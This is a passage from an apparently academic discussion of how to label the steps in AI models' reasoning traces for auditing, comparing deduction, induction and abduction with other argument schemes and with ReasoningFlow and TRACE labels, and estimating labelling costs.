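Deduction, induction and abduction apply to more subjects than most other sets of labels do. Labels such as "test" and "evidence" suit an investigation but would be of little use on a proof, and Henselmans and colleagues chose their thirteen schemes for moral questions. A short list is also easier to learn, and its totals are easier to compare between models. But labellers can agree without a short list, since Visser and colleagues' labellers agreed fairly well on Walton's much longer one.

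The best argument for the three types is that each is linked to a standard of support. The label "Judgment" means that the model interpreted a result, and "Reasoning" means that it inferred something, but an auditor can't learn from either label how to check the step. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's reasoning that builds on the same link, in which software would identify a claim's type before testing it. The paper presents a design and leaves a full evaluation to future work.

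Their own types go beyond Peirce's by separating the claim that two things occur together from the claim that changing one would change the other, and both from a recommendation. This is useful because two claims labeled "induction" can need different amounts of support. "Outages happen on backup nights" and "moving the backup would prevent outages" could both be inductions from the same thirty nights, but the second needs more support, such as a night when someone did move the backup.

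An auditor can both describe what a piece of reasoning does and classify how it supports a conclusion. The auditor could use ReasoningFlow's labels to find the inferences, then give only those a type. The "infer" links would show which premises belong to each conclusion, so the auditor would label whole inferences instead of sentences. Labelling the 1,260 traces automatically cost Lee and colleagues about $2,600, or roughly $2 a trace, and adding a type to each inference would probably cost little more. Plans would keep their own label, and the auditor could check them against what the model was authorised to do.
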